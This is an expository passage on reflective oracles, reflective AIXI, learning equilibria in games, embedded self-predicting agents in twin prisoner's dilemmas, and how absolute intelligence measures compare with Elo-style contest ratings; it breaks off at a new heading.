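The diagonal opponent wins because a deterministic program has a definite next move, which another program can calculate and contradict. Two equal agents could model each other if they had a source of predictions that stayed correct even when an agent used the predictions to do the opposite of what they predicted. No ordinary program can be such a source, but *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) showed that an idealised device can, as long as it sometimes answers at random.

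In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The best-known example is a halting oracle, which determines whether a given program will ever finish. An agent with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict another agent that also has one.

### What the oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question consists of a program M, an input such as the history of a game so far, and a fraction p. The question is whether M outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and the oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. If M always finishes and always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules.

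| Probability that M outputs 1 | The oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Always 1 |
| Less than p | Always 0 |
| Exactly p | 1 or 0 at random, with any odds |

An oracle's answers are independent of one another, even when two programs make the same query, so the probabilities of its answers to each query describe it completely.

Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate the rules with a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were less than 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making q = 1. If q were more than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making q = 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent,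 and then the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues also gave a version of the rules that covers programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5, but it may give either answer in between. In effect, it divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. An agent that considers every possible program can then get a usable prediction from each without waiting for it to finish.

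Leike and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. No program can use one to reliably determine which programs finish, because the oracle's random answers remove the necessary information.

### Matching pennies with a shared oracle

Suppose two agents play one round of matching pennies, and each knows the game and the other's program. Agent 1 wins if the choices match. Let s be the probability that agent 1 plays α, and t the probability that agent 2 does.

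In Fallenstein and colleagues' construction, each agent asks the oracle a single question. The question is whether a small comparison program outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. That program outputs 1 with probability

(expected reward from α − expected reward from β + 1) / 2

which is above 1/2 exactly when α is the better choice. The agent plays α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0. The comparison program has to include the other agent, but that agent only asks the oracle one question too, so the endless chain of simulations never starts.

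For agent 1, α earns t on average and β earns 1 − t, so the formula gives t. For agent 2, α earns 1 − s and β earns s, so the formula gives 1 − s. The oracle's rules therefore require the following:

- If t is above 1/2, agent 1 always plays α, so s = 1. If t is below 1/2, s = 0.
- If s is above 1/2, agent 2 always plays β, so t = 0. If s is below 1/2, t = 1.

If t were above 1/2, s would be 1, which would make t 0. If t were below 1/2, s would be 0, which would make t 1. Both are contradictions, so t = 1/2. Then s must also be 1/2, because any other value would make t 0 or 1. On average, each agent plays α half the time and wins half the time.

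The paradox arose from assuming that each agent could predict the other's actual choice. With a reflective oracle, each agent correctly predicts only the probabilities of the other's choices. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from the agents themselves. An agent does no worse by acting on a random answer, because its two choices are equally good when the other agent is equally likely to make either choice.

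Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this holds for every game in which the players each act once, at the same time. The agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules when it answers their questions. With more than two actions, an agent compares them in turn, keeping the better one each time. The researchers also proved that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

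### Why such oracles exist and how a program can approach one

The self-contradicting program also shows the idea behind the existence proof. A graph can show the oracle's current odds, q, on the horizontal axis and the odds the rules then require on the vertical axis. The required value is 1 to the left of 1/2 and 0 to the right. At exactly 1/2 every value is allowed, so a vertical line joins the two levels. An oracle is consistent where its current and required odds are equal, which happens where the diagonal crosses the vertical line at 1/2. If the oracle could not randomise, the graph would have a gap in the middle and the diagonal would pass through it.

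The full proof does this for all questions at once. It starts with any table of odds, works out how every program would behave with that table, and finds the corrected tables that the rules would then permit. A reflective oracle is a table that is among its own permitted corrections. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if, among other conditions, every mixture of two permitted corrections is also permitted. This condition holds because the oracle may answer at random. The proof is closely related to the standard proof that games have Nash equilibria.

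This proof doesn't provide a way to find the table. Leike and colleagues supplied one that searches in stages. At stage 3, for example, the search assigns the first three questions odds in multiples of 1/8, which gives 9³ = 729 candidate tables. It runs each program in those questions for three steps and rejects any table that already breaks the rules. It then extends a surviving table to the fourth question, with finer odds, and backtracks if no extension works. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the search revises each early entry finitely many times, and the tables settle towards a reflective oracle.

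Computer scientists call such an object limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce successive guesses that approach it but can't determine how close the current guess is. AIXI can't be approximated even in this weak sense. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's doctoral thesis, proves this, and also proves that for any chosen margin, some limit-computable agent comes within that margin of AIXI's performance. One difficulty for any optimal agent is that if two actions are exactly equally good, calculating their values to more decimal places will never confirm the tie. An agent with a reflective oracle doesn't need to detect the tie, because either answer is acceptable.

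### A reflective version of AIXI

One-shot games between agents that know each other's programs involve no learning. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, extended the idea to agents that must learn about their environment. Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, considers only ordinary programs, but the reflective version considers every program that can consult the oracle. Since the predictor is such a program, its hypotheses include worlds that contain the predictor.

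One of these worlds always outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. An ordinary predictor would be wrong every time. The reflective predictor still converges to perfect predictions, meaning that it learns the correct probability of each bit. Here the next bit is 1 with probability 1/2, so the predictor still guesses only half the bits correctly.

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. If it learns that it is in one of these worlds, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world. They expect that real systems that predict each other will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as the output of a program they don't have enough computing power to run.

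### Why a grain of truth is not enough

Leike and colleagues used this idea to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every environment that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can generate. It includes all the computable environments in Legg and Hutter's measure, as well as games against agents that hold beliefs about this same class and choose the best response given those beliefs. An agent can therefore assign positive probability to facing its equal without having to be more powerful than its opponent.

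That doesn't guarantee that two such agents will learn to play well. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies, but neither knows that this is the game. Player 1 repeats α, α, β and player 2 always plays α. If their initial beliefs are suitably dogmatic, both can continue these patterns forever.

This could happen to player 2 if, for example, it were 90% sure that any change of habit would bring a reward of 0 forever, and 10% sure that it was in an ordinary game against a predictable opponent. Its habit earns 1/3 per round, and it would expect a change to earn at most 0.1 on average, so it would keep the habit. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as it does, so it would never get the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

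Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. Player 2 would draw the ordinary game about once in ten attempts. It would then play to win, and its first win would refute the hypothesis that changing its habit brings nothing. To give exploration enough time to be useful, the agent follows each hypothesis until only a small share of its discounted future reward remains. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before and the share is 5%, it draws a new hypothesis after 29 rounds. The share shrinks over time, so the periods get longer.

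If an agent uses Thompson sampling in any environment in the class, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. If every player uses it, it eventually becomes nearly certain that they are all playing nearly best responses to one another, which is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The single-agent result holds even when the other players are not the agent's equals. If a weak opponent follows a pattern that a program could describe, the agent eventually exploits it, whereas a player that tosses a fair coin every round never does.

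### The theorems of 2025

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* completes and corrects this work. In the post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, Wyeth describes it as essentially a journal version of the 2016 paper. The new paper has two main convergence results.

The theorem for known games applies to the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied. Each player assumes the others use strategies that a program with the oracle can carry out, gives every such strategy a positive probability, and plays a best response to those beliefs. Play then almost certainly settles close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing α and β with nearly equal probability.

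Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because the players have no instruction to randomise. A player always has a deterministic best response, but in general no program with access to the oracle can carry it out. The best responses that such programs can carry out use the oracle to break ties, and the oracle's random answers produce the mixed play.

The theorem for unknown games is broader. The game need not repeat, and the players may start without knowing its rules or even that there are other players. There are limit-computable strategies such that, in any computable game, the probability that each player is playing a nearly best response approaches 1. These strategies use Thompson sampling because players who don't know the rules can believe in disasters that the rules exclude, such as one unusual move in matching pennies ending all future rewards.

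Thompson sampling also needs probabilities that add up to 1, since otherwise the draw might produce no hypothesis. The weights 2^(−K) in the universal intelligence measure add up to less than 1. The players in the theorem therefore have to start from somewhat different weights than the measure uses, and the oracle lets them calculate these as precisely as they like.

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that convergence in known repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three earlier authors, construct the necessary set of strategies and prove that it meets the theorem's conditions, which they point out the 2016 paper did not do. They also correct the claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. The earlier definitions covered only binary outputs, so games with more actions had to be translated into bits.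 The new definitions allow any finite set of actions, which can differ between players.

### What the intelligence measure would become

Leike and colleagues suggest 2^(−K) as one possible set of initial beliefs over their class, where K is the complexity of an environment's program. The same weights could define a score:

Υ_O(π) = Σ 2^(−K(T)) · V(π, T)

The sum runs over all environment programs T that can consult the oracle O. If reflective AIXI used the same weights and the same oracle, it would have the highest score by definition. The sum would include games against its equals, so the objection that the ideal agent's peers are missing would not apply.

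Games against reflective AIXI would still count for very little in the score. Its program is fairly short, because it needs only a rule for weighting all programs and a query to the oracle before each move. If that program and the rules of matching pennies take 1,000 bits together, the game has a weight of less than 10^(−301), so an agent that always lost to reflective AIXI could still score almost the maximum. As with a computable opponent, the low weight matters less to an agent that maximises the score exactly.

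Adding a reflective oracle changes almost nothing for ordinary agents. A strong chess program doesn't need an oracle, so its description is about as long as before and a game against it has about the same weight. The larger class mainly adds ideal reasoners, so it includes the ideal agent's peers, but it doesn't give any agent's peers much weight. Extended environments do more for ordinary agents, because a short program can call a copy of whichever agent is being tested.

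The score would depend on the choice of oracle as well as on the reference machine, the dependence Leike and Hutter had found. A program that runs forever gives no output, so the oracle can assign it any output. Wyeth and colleagues use this freedom to show that for any way of assigning probabilities to sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle lets a program generate it. A designer could choose an oracle that gives almost any opponent a very short program, and so a large weight. But this would build the opponent into the definition, just as a contrived reference machine does.

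### One oracle for everyone

All of these results require the agents to consult the same oracle. Sharing an oracle helps them predict each other, and it also determines which solution they reach when several are consistent. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each chooses left or right, and both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. The oracle's rules allow three solutions: both always choose left, both always choose right, or each chooses at random with equal odds. The drivers pass safely every time in the first two cases but only half the time in the third.

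The oracle, rather than the game or the drivers' programs, determines which solution the drivers get, through how it answers questions that have more than one consistent answer. Real drivers need a law or custom for this, and the theory builds one into the oracle without explaining how it arose. If the drivers consulted different oracles, each oracle would answer as if both drivers were using it. One driver might then choose left and the other right, each certain of passing safely. The cooks trained separately in Overcooked V2 had a similar problem when their conventions did not match.

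Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for people in general. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a different kind of oracle that also gives agents a grain of truth, but agents in the same world still share it.

### Equilibrium in the long run

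The convergence theorems do not limit how long convergence takes. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, all the rounds after round 100 together carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. Agents that reached equilibrium in round 101 would still satisfy the theorems, which cover only how each agent's future reward compares with the best it could still get. By then, the agents could already have lost almost everything that counts towards a discounted score.

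Agents that have to learn the game also reach a weaker kind of equilibrium than agents that know each other's programs from the start. Agents with that knowledge respond well in every situation, including ones that never arise. Learners generally don't find out how others would react to moves that nobody makes, so a learner might never discover that its rival would have accepted a better bargain, or that a threat it feared was empty.

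An equilibrium can also be bad for every player. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium, but with the payoffs in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, each player earns only 1/4 per round, compared with 3/4 if both cooperate.

Exploration can even cause the worse result. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. An agent using Thompson sampling may draw the hypothesis that the opponent always cooperates, and defect to exploit it. After that it can never earn more than 1/4 per round. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, since defecting is now the best it can do. Leike's thesis proves a stronger guarantee, that the average loss per round compared with the best policy from the start shrinks towards zero, but only for environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes,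 so the guarantee does not cover this opponent.

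## Agents that predict themselves as well as others

Agents that share a reflective oracle can learn to predict each other, but two copies of the same program may still defect against each other forever in the prisoner's dilemma. Each treats the other's choice as part of its environment, unrelated to its own choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) describes agents that don't assume this and predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent can use its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

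### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by considering every possible sequence of future actions. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces most of this search with a prediction of its own behaviour. It assigns probabilities to the policies it might be following and, separately, to the environments it might be in. At each step it calculates how much reward each action would bring if it then behaved as it predicts, and takes the action that would bring the most. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan similarly, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

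Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 now, or earn nothing now and reach a situation where a good move earns 1 and a bad move earns 0. If it expects to make the good move 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.3, so it takes the 0.5. Once it has learned from similar situations that it makes the good move 90% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9, so it waits. The agent acts as if it had planned two steps ahead, although it compared only its immediate options. As its self-prediction improves, it can in effect plan further ahead.

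Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that the policies Self-AIXI considers possible include its own. They did not prove this for any particular set of policies, but Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues have since used reflective oracles to construct suitable sets. Another assumption is that an unusual action does not leave the agent much further from optimal behaviour than its usual actions do. Meulemans and colleagues show that this fails when the initial probabilities favour short programs, and avoid the assumption by letting their agents plan more steps ahead over time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also calls assumptions in the original proof unjustified. It suggests that Self-AIXI should sometimes act at random, which would bring it close to optimal in the long run without those assumptions.

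### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI is still separate from its environment, because its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its observations and rewards change only its beliefs about the environment. What it learns about its own behavior therefore doesn't help it predict other agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems with this kind of separation, which arise because a real agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about.

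Meulemans and colleagues replace the two sets of beliefs with a single set about universes. A universe is a rule that generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions. The agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in after every action and observation.

For example, suppose the agent and another player each have a fixed habit of cooperating or defecting, and the agent knows neither habit.

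| Universe | Separate beliefs | Linked beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Both defect | 0.25 | 0.4 |

In both columns, each player is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. If the agent finds itself cooperating, the chance that the other player also cooperates stays at 50% with separate beliefs but rises to 80% with linked beliefs.

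Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between an agent's policy and its environment by comparing a universe's probability with what it would be if the two were independent. For the universe where both cooperate, the ratio is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, or 0.68 bits on a logarithmic scale. The average over all four universes is 0.28 bits. They prove that an agent whose beliefs contain no such link acts exactly like one that is not part of its environment.

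Linked beliefs can also improve predictions, because an agent can use what it knows about itself to anticipate how a similar player will act in a new situation. In the example, linked beliefs lower the upper bound on the agent's total prediction error by 0.68 bits if the players are alike and raise it by 1.32 bits if they differ. Meulemans and colleagues caution that these bounds may be loose, so the actual errors could differ by less or not at all.

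### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and knows that its opponent is a copy. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

Suppose first that the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each earns 1.

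An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects its copy to make the same choice. It therefore expects to earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate.

The first agent follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects. The second follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extended both theories to agents that act repeatedly. The evidential version updates its beliefs about universes on the action it is considering, while the causal version updates them only on what it observes. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version because it allows new kinds of cooperation and fits current AI models, which estimate the probability of what comes next given everything so far, including their own actions.

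Cooperating can be the better choice even if the other player is not an exact copy of the agent. Under the linked beliefs above, the other player makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time. Cooperating then earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the choices matched less than 75% of the time, defecting would be better.

### Copies that do not know they are copies

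Meulemans and colleagues also consider two copies that have to discover their similarity. The game repeats, but each agent cares only about the current round, so future rewards give it no reason to cooperate. Each agent assigns probability α to the other player having the same policy as itself, and 1 − α to the other player's policy being drawn independently from the same distribution. Cooperating gains 1 if the other player is a copy and loses 1 if it is not, so an agent cooperates when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

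Suppose α is 0.2, so both agents defect in the first round. The copies see the same history and do not randomise, so they always make the same choice. Independent players would match only by luck, so every match is evidence that the players are copies. The strength of this evidence depends on how common persistent defectors are in the agents' initial beliefs. Suppose that, against an opponent who also defects, a randomly drawn policy has a 55% chance of defecting in round 1, 32.5% in both of the first two rounds, 21% in all of the first three and 10% in every round. The probability that the players are copies then rises from 20% to 31% after round 1, 43% after round 2 and 54% after round 3. Both cooperate from round 4 onwards.

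If α were 0.05, the probability could never rise above 34%, however long the two agents defected together, because persistent defectors would explain the matches too well. The agents would therefore defect forever. In this example, cooperation can begin only if α is above about 0.09.

### Embedded equilibria

Nash equilibrium is defined on the assumption that if one player changed strategy, the others would keep theirs. This assumption rules out cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives without it.

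In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about universes, including its beliefs about what its actions would reveal. Those beliefs must give the correct probabilities for what actually happens, but they can be wrong about actions that nobody takes. For example, two cooperating players might each believe that if they defected, the other would too. Neither defects, so nothing contradicts this belief.

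An embedded equilibrium also defines what players expect after actions that nobody takes. All players use the same probability distribution over possible universes. This distribution reflects how the players are related, for example through shared genes or a shared program. Each player's policy must be a best response to the others' actual policies, and the distribution determines what a player's change of policy would reveal about the others.

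| Equilibrium | What a player expects if it changes its policy | Can both players cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others' strategies stay the same | No |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever its own beliefs imply | Yes, if each expects the other to match a change |
| Embedded | What the shared distribution implies | Yes, if the distribution treats the players as copies |

Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium under a distribution that treats the players as independent, so mutual defection is still possible. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria depend on beliefs that no shared distribution could justify.

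The main convergence theorem extends Kalai and Lehrer's result to these agents. It covers the same kind of repeated game, under three conditions:

- Each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including its own policy.
- Each player gives a positive probability to every finite course of play, so that it can work out what any action would reveal.
- Each player's policy is a best response to its beliefs, including what its actions would reveal.

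For any margin, however small, there is then a time after which the players are very likely to be within that margin of a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they have identical beliefs, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach. The pair with an α of 0.2 and the pair with an α of 0.05 both meet its conditions, but one ends up cooperating and the other defecting.

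A similar but much weaker result covers players who do not know the rules and have private observations. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this setting, any combination of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Ordinary agents with dogmatic beliefs have the same problem. Thompson sampling helps them, but Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting it to linked beliefs for future work.

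### Why short programs make similarity likely

Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor gives agents a reason to expect others to resemble them. Suppose the shortest program for an agent takes 10,000 bits. Describing two copies of that agent takes only slightly more, because the program can be written once and used twice, while describing two unrelated agents of the same complexity takes about 20,000 bits. Agents that share only some code also take fewer bits to describe together than separately. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior which favours short programs always links an agent's policy to its environment.

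They also give two reasons why similarity is common in the real world. Agents may have a common origin, like AI systems built from the same base model or animals with shared genes, or they may independently find the same solution to similar problems.

They conclude that Occam's razor supports a large α in the repeated game. But their argument compares a copy with one particular agent of the same complexity, and the other player could be any of a vast number of agents, many much simpler. If the instruction to reuse the program takes 5 bits, the other player is initially only about 1/32 as likely to be a copy as to be an independent agent. The two copies would start to cooperate only if persistent defectors had a combined probability below 1/32. Always defecting takes a very short program, so the probability of persistent defectors could easily be higher. Whether the copies cooperate therefore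 depends on whether "the same as player 1" or "always defect" has the shorter program on the reference machine. Favouring short programs ensures that an agent considers similarity, but may not give it enough weight to make the agent cooperate.

### Equal scores and different outcomes

Suppose two agents do equally well in every environment without other players, but one has an α of 0.2 and the other 0.05. Over 100 rounds of the repeated game, the first agent earns 197 with its copy, because both defect three times and then cooperate 97 times. The second earns 100 with its copy. No test without other players could reveal this difference, because α doesn't affect how the agents solve a maze or a puzzle.

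The universal intelligence measure includes games, but it tests every agent against the same opponents, so it never compares how well agents do when each plays a copy of itself, for example in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent that cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Agent that defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

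The defector does better against both fixed opponents but worse with its own copy. An extended environment that runs a copy of the agent would reveal this.

A simple ordinary environment can produce the same payoffs as a copy of the agent by reporting the agent's own choice back as the other player's. Legg and Hutter's sum includes this environment, so AIXI might cooperate with its twin because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues give an example of an ordinary agent that learns to cooperate in this way and needs the same α as an embedded agent. They add that a high α is harder to justify for the ordinary agent, because an environment that copies the agent's choice is an ad hoc assumption.

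The measure therefore gives some credit for cooperating with copies, but how much depends on whether the copying environment outweighs the fixed opponents. Those weights depend on program length, not on how often an agent meets its copy or another agent like it.

### Whether a choice should count as evidence

Many philosophers reject evidential reasoning. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent cannot influence its copy's choice and earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the copy does. David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", as when someone avoids a medical test because having one is a sign of being ill. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that the theory is flawed but argue that Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem, does not show this, because some rival theories recommend the same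 choice. The twin prisoner's dilemma is closely related to Newcomb's problem, so cooperating with a copy may be reasonable even if evidential decision theory is wrong in general.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, one commenter described the framework as a mathematically rigorous, embedded form of evidential decision theory and contrasted it with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. The two approaches can lead to different choices if the copies move one after the other. The second player has already seen the first player's move, so its own choice is no longer evidence about that move, and defecting earns 1 more. The first player expects this and defects too. Updateless agents could still cooperate, because each would follow the policy that is best for both copies.

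### Mistaken similarity and unlike peers

An agent that overestimates similarity can lose to players unlike it. If α is 0.6, the agent cooperates in the first round, so an unrelated defector earns 3 and the agent earns 0. The loss is small because a single mismatch proves that the other player is not an exact copy. But an opponent could deliberately match the agent's choices in many unimportant rounds and then defect in an important one. If the agent expects only partial resemblance, it may also need many mismatches to correct its overestimate.

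Even a small difference between two agents can prevent cooperation. Suppose the agent with an α of 0.2 plays an otherwise identical agent with an α of 0.05. Both defect for three rounds, and in round 4 the first cooperates while the second defects. Each now knows that the other is not a copy, so both defect in every later round.

Similarity also cannot help both players in matching pennies, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Success with copies is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would deal with rivals or with partners who reason differently.

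### From the ideal agent to real ones

These agents need an oracle to have a grain of truth. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied what can happen without one. Their agent, joint AIXI, predicts its actions and observations together but considers only ordinary programs, which do not include its own policy. They showed that in an environment where the reward always equals the last action, some sequences of actions would prevent joint AIXI from ever settling on the correct prediction, but they do not know whether it would ever choose such a sequence. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments.

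Meulemans and colleagues give two ways to provide a grain of truth. The first uses a reflective oracle, which lets agents have different initial beliefs and plan indefinitely far ahead. The second uses an oracle the researchers devised, called a reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about a predictor all the agents share. Its advantage is that programs that never finish do not distort the predictions. But all agents must have the same initial beliefs, and they can ask only a limited number of questions before each action, which limits how many steps ahead they can plan. Both methods describe ideal agents that no real computer could run.

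Real agents would have to approximate the ideal predictor. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that a small average error in training can hide large errors in unlikely environments. The possible error grows in proportion to 2^K, where K is the environment's complexity, so in a 30-bit environment it could be about a billion times the average training error. A planner can make this worse by choosing actions whose results its model overestimates. Suwandi does not study self-prediction, but warns that training a model to predict actions and responses together is not enough to meet the conditions for these guarantees. So although language models trained on whole conversations resemble embedded agents in what they predict, the convergence theorems do not automatically apply to them.

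## Absolute scores compared with ratings from contests

No real computer could run a reflective or embedded agent, so comparing actual systems requires a simpler measure. With an absolute measure, such as universal intelligence, a system's score depends only on its own results on a set of tasks, regardless of who else takes the test. With a contest rating, the score comes from games between the systems. An absolute measure therefore covers performance against opponents only if its tasks include them.

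### Where an opponent could enter an absolute definition

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over some range of tasks. The definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two programs reach the same level at a new game, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent.

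The definition leaves the range of tasks open, so a task could include an opponent. But an opponent who also learns makes skill hard to measure. Suppose two beginners play 1,000 games of chess against each other and improve equally fast. Each wins half the games at the start and half at the end, so their win rates don't show the improvement. To measure it, a tester would need an opponent whose skill stays the same, such as a saved copy of one player from the first day.

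Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks began as puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes their standard as an ordinary person facing a new puzzle. It adds that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Puzzles in that class do not include an opponent who reacts to the solver.

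*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10% of the score. The list comes from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built on a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Understanding other minds is worth 2%, as part of reasoning. In the sample question, Mary takes a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside to the cashier, and the system has to decide whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 earned the full 2%. The 3% for voice includes conversation, but only whether the system avoids long delays and interruptions. Educated adults can bargain, bluff and coordinate, so the informal definition covers these skills, but the scoring does not test them. A system that answers questions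 about Mary correctly might still do badly against someone trying to mislead it.

### Difficulty measured in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) returns to the mathematics behind the universal intelligence measure. Its test, C-test ONE, asks a system to continue a sequence. One sequence starts with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the rule is to go clockwise around the Mediterranean.

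The reference machine is a small language model, mainly Qwen3-14B. An item's difficulty is the sum of two numbers, both in bits. The first is based on the most probable hint that lets the model continue the sequence correctly, using the probability the model assigns to the hint after seeing the sequence. A probability of one in 2^40 gives 40 bits. The second is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that the model processes and writes in continuing the sequence. If it needs 1,024 tokens, this adds 10 bits, for a difficulty of 50 bits. Each additional bit doubles the work for a systematic search through possible hints.

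A second language model invents the sequences, and the procedure then filters them. Each sequence must have only one reasonable continuation. For example, a, b, b, c, c would fail because the next letter could be c (if the nth letter appears n times) or d (if every letter after a appears twice). Of 151 candidates, 107 gave consistent results, 71 of those had an unquestionable continuation, and Qwen3-14B could solve 51 of those with a hint.

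Twelve models took the test, from the small OLMo-2-7B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the 51 items, the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so the models usually failed on the items the method rated as hard. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. For the ten models that also appear in Epoch AI's index of general capability, ability had a correlation of 0.76 with the index. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate fell below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item was at 380 bits. A weak model can therefore help set questions that are too hard for a much stronger one.

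The sequences do not react to the system under test. Hernández-Orallo lists the restriction to sequences as a limitation and suggests small games as a next step. Games could change the calculation behind the weight objection, because a language model can turn a short phrase into an opponent. "Play chess like a cautious club player" might take some 50 bits, while an ordinary programming language would need thousands to describe such a player. The description can be this short only because the model's training has already supplied the player, as in Alexander's language with a single character for an intelligent program. The opponent would also be no better than the model that plays it, so Qwen3-14B could rarely provide a peer for the strongest systems.

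A test can use games without matching players against opponents of equal ability. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 popular computer games and gave them to seven AI models and 106 people. They chose games that people design and enjoy because a universal distribution would consist mostly of games that nobody would want to play. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, as a geometric mean across the games. People and models played separately, so the human scores served as a standard, much as in a written exam.

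### The Elo formula

Contest ratings usually follow the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If agents i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted probability that i wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%. After a game, agent i's new rating is

r_i + k · (S − P)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and k is usually 16 or 32. With k at 32, a player with a lead of 200 points gains about 8 for winning and loses about 24 for losing.

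Only the difference between two ratings affects the prediction, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any predictions. Beating a much weaker opponent also adds little to a rating, only about a third of a point for a player with an 800-point lead. An agent therefore can't earn a high rating by repeatedly beating simple programs, whereas simple environments can supply almost all of an agent's universal intelligence score.

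### A cycle and a copy

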